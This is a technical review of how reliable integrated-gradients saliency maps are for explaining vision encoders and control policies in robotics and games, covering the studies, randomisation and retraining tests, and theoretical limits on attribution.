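A robot may have several cameras while training in simulation but only one when deployed. Dunion and Albrecht address this with Multi-View Disentanglement (MVD), which uses two encoders of 50 units each. For each camera image, the shared encoder should return a vector that is the same from all viewpoints, and the private encoder should return a vector specific to that camera.

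One training objective pulls together the shared vectors of different cameras at the same moment and pushes them away from the shared vectors of other moments and from the private vectors. A second objective pushes apart the private vectors of different cameras, while keeping those of one camera similar from one moment to the next. During training, the policy head receives one shared and one private vector from randomly chosen cameras, so it cannot learn to depend on having all the cameras.

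Dunion and Albrecht drew maps for two of their six tasks. In Panda Reach, an arm moves its hand to a target position in view of three cameras. In MetaWorld Soccer, an arm guides a ball into a goal in view of two cameras. They used one image per camera and made a shared map and a private map for each image, ten maps in total. Each map combines 50 units.

The shared maps highlighted what every camera could see, such as the goal position in both tasks. In Panda Reach, the private map for the hand camera highlighted the hand, and the one for the front camera highlighted the edge of the table. In Soccer, the private map for the hand camera highlighted the right edge of the goal post, which the robot hides from the other camera. The researchers suggest that this edge may help the agent guide the ball. The table edge counts as private information because the hand camera cannot see it, but how it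 would help the agent reach a target is less obvious.

The Soccer maps also leave out one of the policy's inputs. In the MetaWorld tasks, the policy receives the hand's position and the gripper's width directly as numbers, so it could still be using the hand's position even if the hand is dim on a map.

Dunion and Albrecht also conclude that the trained policy relies more on the shared part, because the largest attribution on the shared maps exceeds the largest on the corresponding private maps. But the largest attribution is a poor measure of reliance, because it depends on how concentrated the attribution is. A total attribution of 1 has a maximum of 1 if it falls on a single pixel, but only 0.01 if it is spread evenly over 100 pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared increases the ratio between these maxima from 100 to 10,000. A shared vector that depends on a small goal marker could therefore seem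 far more important than a private vector that depends just as strongly on a whole robot arm.

To weight the maps, they had already attributed the policy's output to each of the 100 units. Comparing the totals for the shared and private units would have answered the question more directly, without using pixels.

The success rates come from 20 episodes for each of five training runs. Policies trained with MVD could solve many of the tasks from any single camera, even where an agent trained on that camera alone had learned nothing. An earlier method that combines all the cameras did as well as MVD when it had every camera but failed when it had only one. Agents without a private encoder did worse than full MVD in every task except Panda Reach. This suggests that the private encoder helps during training, but the comparison does not measure how much the finished policy uses it.

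Before presenting the maps, Dunion and Albrecht cite work by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) showing that methods such as integrated gradients can fail to beat random guessing when researchers use them to infer a model's behaviour. They say they include the maps "for completeness". A paragraph later, they draw a conclusion about the policy's reliance on the shared part without repeating this caution.

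In *DisDP*, Vanjani, Mattes and colleagues (2025) applied the same division to imitation learning, using a policy that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They made their maps with Grad-CAM, which sums the channels of a convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients. Grad-CAM needs no baseline, but its maps are coarse and their values do not sum to a change in the output.

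*DisDP* shows a shared and a private map from each of four cameras for one task, closing a box, but does not score the maps. Vanjani and colleagues find the edges of the box in the shared maps, and robot joints and table shadows in the private ones. They infer that the shared part preserves essential information when a camera fails. They test this inference by measuring success rates on ten tasks, with three seeds and 25 attempts per task.

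| Missing camera | Same policy without the division | With shared and private parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.896 |
| Left | 0.068 | 0.440 |
| Right | 0.196 | 0.632 |
| Wrist | 0.292 | 0.420 |
| Front | 0.040 | 0.060 |

The division helps a great deal when the left or right camera is missing, but hardly at all when the front camera is missing. Success then falls from 0.896 to 0.060, which suggests that the shared vectors from the other three cameras don't contain everything essential. These figures are averages over ten tasks, so closing the box could be an exception.

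### Editing a network to test an attribution

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked their interpretation of a network by changing the network. Their agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it must reach a coin while avoiding saws, enemies and lava. They used integrated gradients to attribute the value function, the network's estimate of the agent's chance of success, to features in a hidden layer. This measures which internal features affect an output, whereas the cartpole maps show which pixels affect a unit.

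The hidden layer is the third of five convolutional layers and has 32 channels. The baseline sets all of them to zero, and the integral is approximated using ten evenly spaced points. Every value in a convolutional layer has a position, so the attributions can still be drawn over the game image. Hilton and colleagues then reduced the channels to a few features and labelled each one by looking at the patches of game images that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, others to saws or to enemies moving left.

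To test the labels, they edited the weights of the next layer so that layer no longer received a given feature, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
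| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw feature made failures at saws about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged, which confirms that the network uses the feature to avoid saws. The edited agent still did far better than an agent that could not see saws at all (last row), so the network must have other ways of detecting saws, which the attributions missed.

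The article also includes a rare test of how far two people agree about such pictures. Two researchers judged whether features were interpretable in 14 networks trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels, based on whether the features responded to consistent objects and had sensible attributions. Both found more interpretable features in networks trained on many levels. But for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call the process subjective and noisy. The cartpole maps require similar judgements but had no comparable check.

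Correlations in the game could also distort attributions to individual objects. In one frame, the saw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens because some objects tend to occur together, as coins and long walls do at the end of a level. Suppose the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The agent would behave almost identically in both cases, but in the second the map would show a negative attribution for the wall. A network in the cartpole study could likewise divide the effect between length and colour in different ways.

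### Driving, navigation and robot arms

Recent work applies attribution to vision-language-action models, large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. These studies mostly explain the actions rather than the units of an encoder.

*TuringPAI* (2026), a report from the carmaker XPeng, uses integrated gradients on a driving model that receives four frames from each of seven cameras and plans the next six seconds. To check whether a compressed version of the image encoder keeps the information needed for planning, XPeng's engineers attributed the planned trajectory to the pixels of the last frame and compared the compressed and uncompressed versions' maps by eye. The main text shows two scenes, both left turns.

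In the daytime scene, both versions highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian. At night they highlight the traffic signal and parts of the car in front, with weaker attributions in the darker surroundings. The method description omits the baseline, and a black one could by itself explain the weak attributions in the dark. It also omits how the engineers reduced a 72-point trajectory to the single number that integrated gradients requires.

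The position errors of the two versions differed by no more than 1.2% on 436,000 validation frames. This is much stronger evidence for compression than the maps of two scenes. The compressed version's map highlighted a person or vehicle at the front left that is less apparent on the other version's map. The engineers say only that this may indicate an additional cue.

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) scored maps for four policies that navigate buildings by following written instructions. For 200 decision points, they marked by hand the parts of the image that matter for the next move. They then made two kinds of map. One used integrated gradients on the model's internal vectors for the image and text, starting from corrupted copies of those vectors. The other used an intervention score, which measures how much the planned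 path changes when parts of the image are blurred. The table shows what share of the highest-ranked pixels lay inside the marked areas.

| Policy | Intervention score, top 1% | IG, top 1% | Intervention score, top 50% | IG, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

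Among the top 1% of pixels, integrated gradients agreed less with the human markings than the other method did for three of the policies, and about as much for the fourth. Its maps also looked more diffuse. Makowski and colleagues suggest that gradients may fade over the long path back through the model. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking of pixels, whose score would equal the marked share of the image, so it is hard to tell how far above chance either method is.

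The score also measures how well a map agrees with people, not how accurately it describes the policy. If a policy steers by an irrelevant doormat, an accurate map highlights the doormat and scores badly. Makowski and colleagues use the same scores to compare the two methods and to conclude that the policies are about as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones. But a low score could come from a poor map or from a policy that relies on irrelevant cues, and the markings are not enough to tell which.

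Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced the intervention score in *Embodied Interpretability* and compared it with a robot arm's success instead of human markings. They calculated what share of the highest-scoring part of the image covered things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections or distracting objects. Across 41 tasks and five seeds, with 25 attempts each, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate.

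Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried five cut-offs, and this one gave the strongest correlation. The 41 tasks include both familiar and new ones. Familiarity could both raise success and reduce the irrelevant share, so the correlation does not prove that distraction causes failure. The researchers compared their score with attention weights and the size of the model's internal vectors, but not with integrated gradients.

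Two other studies from 2026 combine maps with masking, but they use the plain gradient. The policy in *See like a Robot* (2026) receives each pixel's three-dimensional coordinates as well as its colour. Gradients of the predicted motion with respect to the coordinates were concentrated on the target object, while those with respect to colour were more spread out. Masking the coordinates of the target and the robot reduced success on eight pick-and-place tasks from 52.9% to 42.1%. The policy evidently uses the coordinates, but the drop cannot be attributed to the target alone because the mask also covered the robot.

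*STAR* (2026) adjusts a model's internal action vectors while the robot runs and compares gradient maps with and without the adjustment. Without it, the gradients were often weak on the object the robot had to handle, or spread over the robot and the background. The paper presents these maps as qualitative and also uses masking to test whether the internal state behind the action is sensitive to the object.

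## Noise, fragility and insensitivity in gradient-based saliency maps

Saliency maps often look speckled, with bright and dark pixels side by side on an evenly coloured surface. Some of this noise comes from the network itself, and integrated gradients (IG) removes only part of it. The best-known tests, which used image classifiers, found that tiny image changes can rearrange a map, that a network with random weights can still produce a recognisable picture, and that pixels ranked highly by IG may be no more informative than random ones. Critics have challenged all these tests, and their objections affect what the results mean for an encoder unit.

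### Why neighbouring pixels get different attributions

Each ReLU in a network is on or off for a given image. When a small change in the image switches one, the gradient jumps. The running encoder has well over 100,000 ReLUs, so even a slight change can switch many of them. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) add that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes plain gradient maps noisy.

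A unit that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for two neighbouring pixels has gradient (1, 0) at (0.51, 0.50). If the first pixel darkens to 0.49, about five grey levels, the gradient becomes (0, 1). IG with a black baseline also jumps, from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.50), although the output changes by only 0.01. Averaging gradients along the line from black doesn't help because the same pixel is brighter all along it.

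Averaging works better when a bias makes the line cross the switch. For $\max(x_1,\ 0.5x_2 + 0.25)$, the same darkening changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 0.5), but the integrated gradients change only from (0.020, 0.240) to (0, 0.250), because the second pixel determines the output along at least 96% of the line in both cases. IG therefore smooths out switches that the line crosses well before the image, but not those that it runs alongside.

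The running encoder has another source of speckle. Its first layer uses 3 by 3 windows with a stride of two, so each pixel not near the border lies in one, two or four windows, depending on whether its row and column numbers are odd or even. With independent random weights, the gradient is typically twice as large for a pixel in four windows as for a pixel in one. This produces a regular grid unrelated to the scene, which training may strengthen or weaken.

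A speckled saliency map can also be accurate. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that gradient maps of ordinary classifiers barely resemble the image, while classifiers that withstand larger disturbances have clearer maps. If a network reacts to scattered pixels, a smooth map misrepresents it. Mehrpanah and colleagues criticize Grad-CAM for this, saying it explains a smoother substitute for the network.

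### Small image changes that rearrange the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much a saliency map can change while the classifier's answer stays the same. They computed integrated gradients for 512 photographs that SqueezeNet classified correctly, using 100 points and an average-colour baseline. They then randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The same was true of the plain gradient and DeepLIFT.

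Ghorbani and colleagues also searched for the most damaging change within the same limit. The search took 300 small steps to lower the attributions of the original top pixels or move the map's centre of mass, and kept only images whose label was unchanged. The gradient of a ReLU network gives such a search no direction, so they used a smooth approximation to find the images and then tested them on the original network. In a variant that targeted a chosen region, they moved the attribution for a truck to a cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate but was still vulnerable.

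Random noise changed local patches of the maps but left their overall shape largely intact. The overlap score overstates the damage because it is based on the top 1,000 pixels, so it partly measures which speckles are brightest. Anyone analysing their own policy is also more likely to encounter camera noise than a deliberate attack.

To explain the fragility, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse an output $g(w^\top x)$. A small image change $\delta$ alters the gradient at each pixel by the relative amount

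$$w^\top\delta\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

If every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ becomes $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which can grow with the number of pixels. This fits the finding that maps of small images were more stable. But in this one-layer model, the map changes by the same proportion at every pixel, so a rescaled map would stay the same. The pattern can change only with more layers, in which different ReLUs can switch.

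The test by Ghorbani and colleagues undermines general claims drawn from a single map, such as "this unit responds to the gripper". They do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the perturbed image, and the network's sensitivity really differs between them. Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness at both. Running the test on an encoder unit requires a limit on how far the unit's value may move, perhaps 0.01, because there is no class label to hold fixed.

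### Replacing learned weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones in stages, from the output towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for the classifier Inception-v3. They also tested smaller networks that classify images of digits and clothing, and repeated the test randomising only one layer at a time.

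They measured similarity by rank correlation, with and without absolute values, and by two measures of visual structure. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness, and histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) summarise the directions of edges. To calibrate the scores, they compared IG maps with random noise and found average similarities below 0.005 on all four measures.

Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of Inception-v3 were randomized. Similarity scores based on absolute values and visual structure reflected this resemblance to the original map, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Plain gradient maps passed this test of whether maps change when the weights do. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through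 the network, hardly changed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they reached more than 95% accuracy on the training set. These networks had memorised the labels without learning what a digit looks like. The signs of their integrated gradients differed from those of a properly trained network, but the shape of the digit was still clear, so a viewer could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

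### How random weights produce a sensible picture

The digit and the bird survive because of IG's final multiplication by the difference between the image and the baseline. For a linear unit and a black baseline, the result is $w_i x_i$, so random weights turn the map into a noisy copy of the image. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value, which would violate completeness, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

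The usual ways of cleaning up a map make the copy of the input frame in it clearer. Suppose a grey floor with brightness 0.8 covers 90% of a frame, and a robot with brightness 0.1 covers the rest. Two linear units have independent, normally distributed weights with a mean of zero, so they share only the frame. The table gives the expected correlation between their maps, ignoring the robot's border.

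| Processing | Signed attributions | Absolute attributions |
|---|---|---|
| One colour channel | 0 | 0.12 |
| Three channels added | 0 | 0.29 |
| Three channels added, then averaged over 3 by 3 pixels | 0 | 0.78 |

On the last absolute map, the floor is eight times as bright as the robot, with only slight speckle. The map looks like a convincing explanation, even though the weights contain no information about robots or floors.

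Convolution can add outlines even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. They are all on or all off where the image is uniform, but the pattern changes at an edge, so edges also show up in the plain gradient. The effect is probably weaker in the running example's encoder because its linear layer has separate weights for each position.

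### The dispute over absolute values

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended IG against an earlier paper that relied on absolute values, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They first objected that black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image, inflate the rank correlation between the two maps being compared. These pixels match the black baseline, so both maps are zero there. In a simulation with two random positive vectors, setting both to zero in the same half of their positions raised the rank correlation above 0.8.

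Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digit images. When they used only pixels that differed from the baseline, the correlation between absolute attributions dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, and levelled off at about 0.4. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit image had an average correlation of 0.424, so the image alone explains the remaining correlation. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero.

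They also point out that the attributions of a randomised classifier sum to almost zero because its score for the original class collapses. Rescaling each map hides this small sum. The sum is less useful for detecting a random encoder unit, since layer normalisation can give the unit as wide a range of values as a trained one.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* followed this exchange and reports both signed and absolute comparisons. Its results agree with the reply's claim that the signs of IG depend on the learned weights. But this test is easy to pass, because the random linear units above also have a signed correlation of zero, although their absolute maps are copies of the frame. Dunion and colleagues publish absolute values from a black baseline, the combination that best preserves the image. Sundararajan and Taly themselves say more work is needed on how people interpret such pictures.

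### What recent randomisation tests found

How sensitive integrated gradients appears to randomisation depends on the network and the similarity score. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which explains a medical image classifier, found that integrated gradients maps changed more than those of the other methods after full randomisation, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 to the original map. The classifier's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. A smooth map without negative values can therefore score highly on cosine similarity even when the ranking of its patches has changed completely.

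On the photograph classifier ResNet-50, *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that IG's rankings were among the best preserved, slightly ahead of two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation at about 0.25. The paper left out SSIM because of criticism by Alexander Binder and colleagues.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check, citing published shortcomings of starting the randomization at the output. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still detect the same edges, so any accurate method should produce somewhat similar maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists variants that start from the input or average the results over noisy copies of the image.

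*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) comes closer to explaining encoder units, because it explains the distance between the vectors a network computes for two inputs. It uses random masks instead of gradients. Shuffling the weights of successive layers, starting from either end of the network, lowered the rank correlation with the original map to 0.30 or less. But shuffling one particular layer alone left a correlation of 0.92, so testing a single layer can be misleading.

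Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative in practice.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test whether highly ranked pixels contain information that a classifier needs. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top share with the average colour, and trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new networks should be much less accurate.

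The retraining is meant to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images still reached 63.53%.

The table shows the accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs, after the top 90% of pixels were replaced. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 photographs of dishes. For IG, Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline and 25 points.

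| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| IG with SmoothGrad-Squared | 29.41 | 14.93 | 27.81 |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest did less damage than removing random ones. This was partly because the ranking ran from the most positive attribution to the most negative, so strongly negative pixels were removed last, even if they contained a lot of information. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which ranks them by magnitude, all the basic methods did slightly better than random, and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better.

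Other groups also found IG weak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that IG satisfies its axioms but is poor at highlighting the pixels that contribute most.

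The retrained network is not the one that produced the map, a limitation Hooker and colleagues accept. They argue that if accuracy drops, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, either those pixels didn't matter or other pixels contain the same information. In the coloured cartpole, a policy might rely entirely on the pole's colour. A new policy trained without the colour could learn to use the pole's length and perform almost as well, even though the original map was correct.

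The retrained network may also learn from the removal itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are new cues. For example, if the pixels removed according to a ranking are exactly those that outline a bird, the network could still recognize the bird from the shape of the gap.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the RemOve-And-Retrain benchmark is biased towards blurry maps. They processed finished maps without using the network or the data, which could not add information about how the network decides but often improved the benchmark score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported that one method caught up with its smoother competitors after simple smoothing. Removing the top-ranked pixels of a speckled map leaves neighbours that look much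 the same, whereas removing those of a smooth map takes out a whole patch.

This bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared scored well, since Hooker and colleagues observed that it seemed to remove whole objects. Its good score is therefore weak support for the smoothed maps of Dunion and Albrecht. The benchmark is better evidence about the information in a set of images than about how a particular network uses it.

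Applying it to a control policy would be harder, because an agent retrained on altered frames also acts differently and so collects different frames. For a single unit, one could instead train a new network to predict the unit's recorded values from altered frames. This keeps the data fixed, but the redundancy problem remains.

### Tests on game-playing agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) repeated the randomisation test on agents for four Atari games, with 1,000 game states each. They tested five methods that alter parts of the image and record how the agent's output changes. Most of the maps changed considerably as the weights became random, with two exceptions.

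Noise Sensitivity depended little on the output layer. It measures changes across all actions at once, and the problem largely disappeared when Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action. This is a reason to attribute one action component at a time in a robot policy. The other exception, LIME, divides the image into patches before scoring them. The patch borders don't depend on the network's weights, which probably explains LIME's high HOG similarity.

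Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, dispute the finding that guided backpropagation merely detects edges. Its maps looked different for well and poorly trained Atari agents and helped the researchers find two programming errors in one network. They found plain gradients too noisy to be much use for debugging. They judged the maps by eye, so their examples show that guided backpropagation can be useful but do not refute the measurements of Adebayo and colleagues.

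*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* traced relevance back from neurons in the last hidden layer and added it up for each object in a version of Pong. Doubling the size of the ball substantially increased its relevance even before training began, which shows that the image itself affects the map. The researchers therefore use the same frames throughout training, so that changes in the map must come from changes in the weights. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method placed more than 60% of their relevance on the background.

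None of these three studies tested integrated gradients (IG). They suggest that the image and the choice of output can mislead people about agents as well as classifiers, but they do not show how much a unit's IG map would change if the weights were random.

### Running the randomisation test on an encoder unit

The randomisation test starts at the encoder's linear layer because a unit's value doesn't depend on the policy head. Randomising the head therefore cannot change the unit's map. It should change a policy-weighted map, so the test for that map needs the head as an additional first stage.

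1. Choose about 100 frames from different parts of the task and compute the unit's maps with the trained encoder.
2. Replace the weights of the linear layer with new random ones and reset the scales and shifts of the layer normalisation. Then randomise the convolutional layers one after another, from the last to the first.
3. Compute the maps again at each stage, with the same baseline and the same rules for merging colours and frames.
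4. Compare them with the original maps, with and without signs, using only pixel values that differ from the baseline. Add a measure of visual structure and the overlap of the top 10% of pixels.
5. Repeat with ten sets of random weights and compare the fully random encoders with one another.

The last step, comparing two random encoders, gives the reference level. If their absolute maps correlate at 0.7, then a correlation of 0.7 between the trained and random maps reflects the frame and the architecture. Much of what people see in the trained map would then be there without any training. Printing a random map next to the trained one would let readers judge this.

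The sign of a tanh unit is arbitrary, so signed maps need the adjustment used by Huber and colleagues, who compare each map with both the original and its inverted copy and keep the higher similarity. Keeping the higher value slightly raises the similarity expected by chance, so the comparisons between random encoders need the same adjustment.

The new weights should come from the same distribution as the encoder's initial weights. Adebayo and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01 for their small convolutional network. If every layer of the running encoder had weights this small, the linear layer's outputs would vary by only about 0.00006 for ordinary frames, too little for layer normalisation to rescale properly. The units would then stay close to zero and behave unlike those of a normal untrained encoder.

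The completeness gap needs checking at every stage, because evenly spaced points work especially badly for an encoder with fresh weights and zero biases. Without this check, a numerical error in the random encoder's map could look like an effect of learning. With 50 points, 100 frames, five stages and ten sets of weights, the test takes 255,000 gradients for one unit, about as many as mapping all 56 units for 91 frames.

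## Testing whether a highlighted region is what the unit responds to

A bright pole on a unit's saliency map means that the pole's pixels received attribution, but the unit could be responding to the pole's length, colour, angle or position. To test whether the unit encodes length, researchers can change only the pole's length and record how the unit's value changes. This often takes less computation than producing the map.

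### Why an attribution can fit any local behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which Dunion and Albrecht cite as a caution, proves a limit on what attributions reveal. It treats reading an attribution as choosing between two hypotheses about how the output changes when one input moves by up to $\delta$ from its value in the image. For example, one hypothesis might be that the unit ignores a pixel value, and the other that it responds to it.

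Sensitivity is the probability that the reader answers "responds" when the unit does respond, and specificity is the probability of answering "ignores" when it does not. Both refer to the worst case among the functions that fit each hypothesis. Someone who never looks at the attribution and answers "responds" with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$. The theorem states that no rule based on the attribution does better:

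$$\mathrm{Sensitivity} + \mathrm{Specificity} \le 1.$$

The proof needs four conditions. First, the method must satisfy completeness. Second, it must satisfy a weak form of linearity, meaning that if the output is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Third, the baseline must lie outside the range, which a black baseline does for any pixel value above $\delta$. Fourth, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

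A function of one pixel value shows the mechanism. Suppose the value is 0.8 in the image, the baseline is black, and the question is what the unit does between 0.6 and 1. Let the pixel's contribution to the unit be

$$f(x) = c + s\,x + t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.6).$$

Linearity lets us ignore what the other pixels add, and the attribution then equals $f(0.8) - f(0)$ by completeness. The table lists the values that four choices of $c$, $s$ and $t$ produce.

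| Between 0.6 and 1, the unit | $f(0)$ | $f(0.6)$ | $f(0.8)$ | $f(1)$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| stays flat | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| falls | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| rises | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The first three functions receive the same attribution even though they behave differently near the image. The first and last behave identically near the image, but their attributions have opposite signs because the functions differ between 0 and 0.6, a range the question was not about.

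Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that, for any behaviour near the image and any number, the class contains a model with that behaviour and that number as its attribution. They extend the result to groups of inputs, so treating the whole pole as one region does not avoid the problem. The running encoder does not meet the exact conditions because layer normalisation and tanh are not piecewise linear. But each function in the table needs only one ReLU, so an encoder could come very close to any of them.

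The theorem covers two tasks for which people often use attributions. One is recourse, which means deciding whether to raise or lower an input to increase the output. The other is finding spurious features, which requires knowing whether the output reacts to an input at all. For an encoder, the first task means checking whether brightening a pole pixel would increase the unit's activation, and the second means checking whether the unit depends on that pixel.

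### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every rule for reading attributions fails on some model, but a rule may still work on a trained encoder.

Bilodeau and colleagues considered functions of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They report that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at the image between 25% and 50% of the time. Their proof drops a term that vanishes only if the baseline values average zero, and it also requires the average of their $n$th powers to exceed one half. A single black image does not meet both requirements. For a black baseline, the same calculation gives about 15% for $n = 2$, rising towards 34% as $n$ grows.

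They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. IG was close to chance on both tasks in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the experiments tested what happens when one pixel changes by up to 10% of its range. Few people use a saliency map to predict that, and a map could fail this test and still locate the right object.

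The gradient at the image still correctly predicts how the unit responds to a small enough change, and all the common methods give the right answer for a linear model. Completeness also holds, so attributions computed from a simulator-rendered baseline sum to the effect of the intervention.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. Suppose the output never changes more than $K$ times as fast as the input, and the aim is to detect a response of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, a simple test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

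$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{K\delta}\right)^n .$$

For $K = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each trial succeeds with probability 0.4, so five trials detect 92% of such responses. With ten pixels that can vary independently, the same detection rate takes roughly 20,000 trials, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Testing every combination of values for a pole's pixels is therefore impractical. A simulator reduces the problem to one dimension, because a single setting changes the length of the whole pole.

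### Maps of units that training has pushed apart

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained autoencoders with a disentanglement penalty, which encourages units to encode different properties. Strengthening the penalty did not reliably make the units' maps less correlated, as it should have if the maps showed what each unit encodes.

For each dataset, they also looked at individual maps from the autoencoder whose unit maps overlapped least, which should have been the easiest to interpret. One unit reacted to an image of a digit but not to a similar image. Another unit's map covered the interior of one square but only the edges of a second. Several units' maps highlighted the same part of the same image.

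A second measurement was more favourable. For pixel $i$, let $p_{ij}$ be unit $j$'s share of the absolute attributions. The entropy

$$S_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

is zero when one unit has all the attribution and reaches its maximum when all units have equal shares. Average entropy fell as the penalty grew, with a rank correlation of −0.56 for the digits and −0.76 for the shapes. Fewer units therefore shared each pixel. But the averages stayed fairly close to their maxima, about 1.1 for three units and 1.8 for six, so most pixels still belonged to several units. Entropy also falls when a unit goes quiet, as one of the six seemed to do, even if the others remain as mixed as before.

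The experiment uses the strength of the penalty as a proxy for how well the units separated the properties, but doesn't measure the separation directly. Overlapping maps could therefore mean either that the maps are uninformative or that the training failed. The shapes are generated from known settings of position and scale, so changing one setting at a time and recording the units' responses would distinguish these explanations.

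### Deletion and insertion scores

Many papers evaluate a map by removing pixels. The deletion score replaces the highest-ranked pixels first and adds up the model's output after each replacement. If those pixels support the output, it falls quickly and the score is low. The insertion score starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a high score is good. Both scores are computed without retraining the network.

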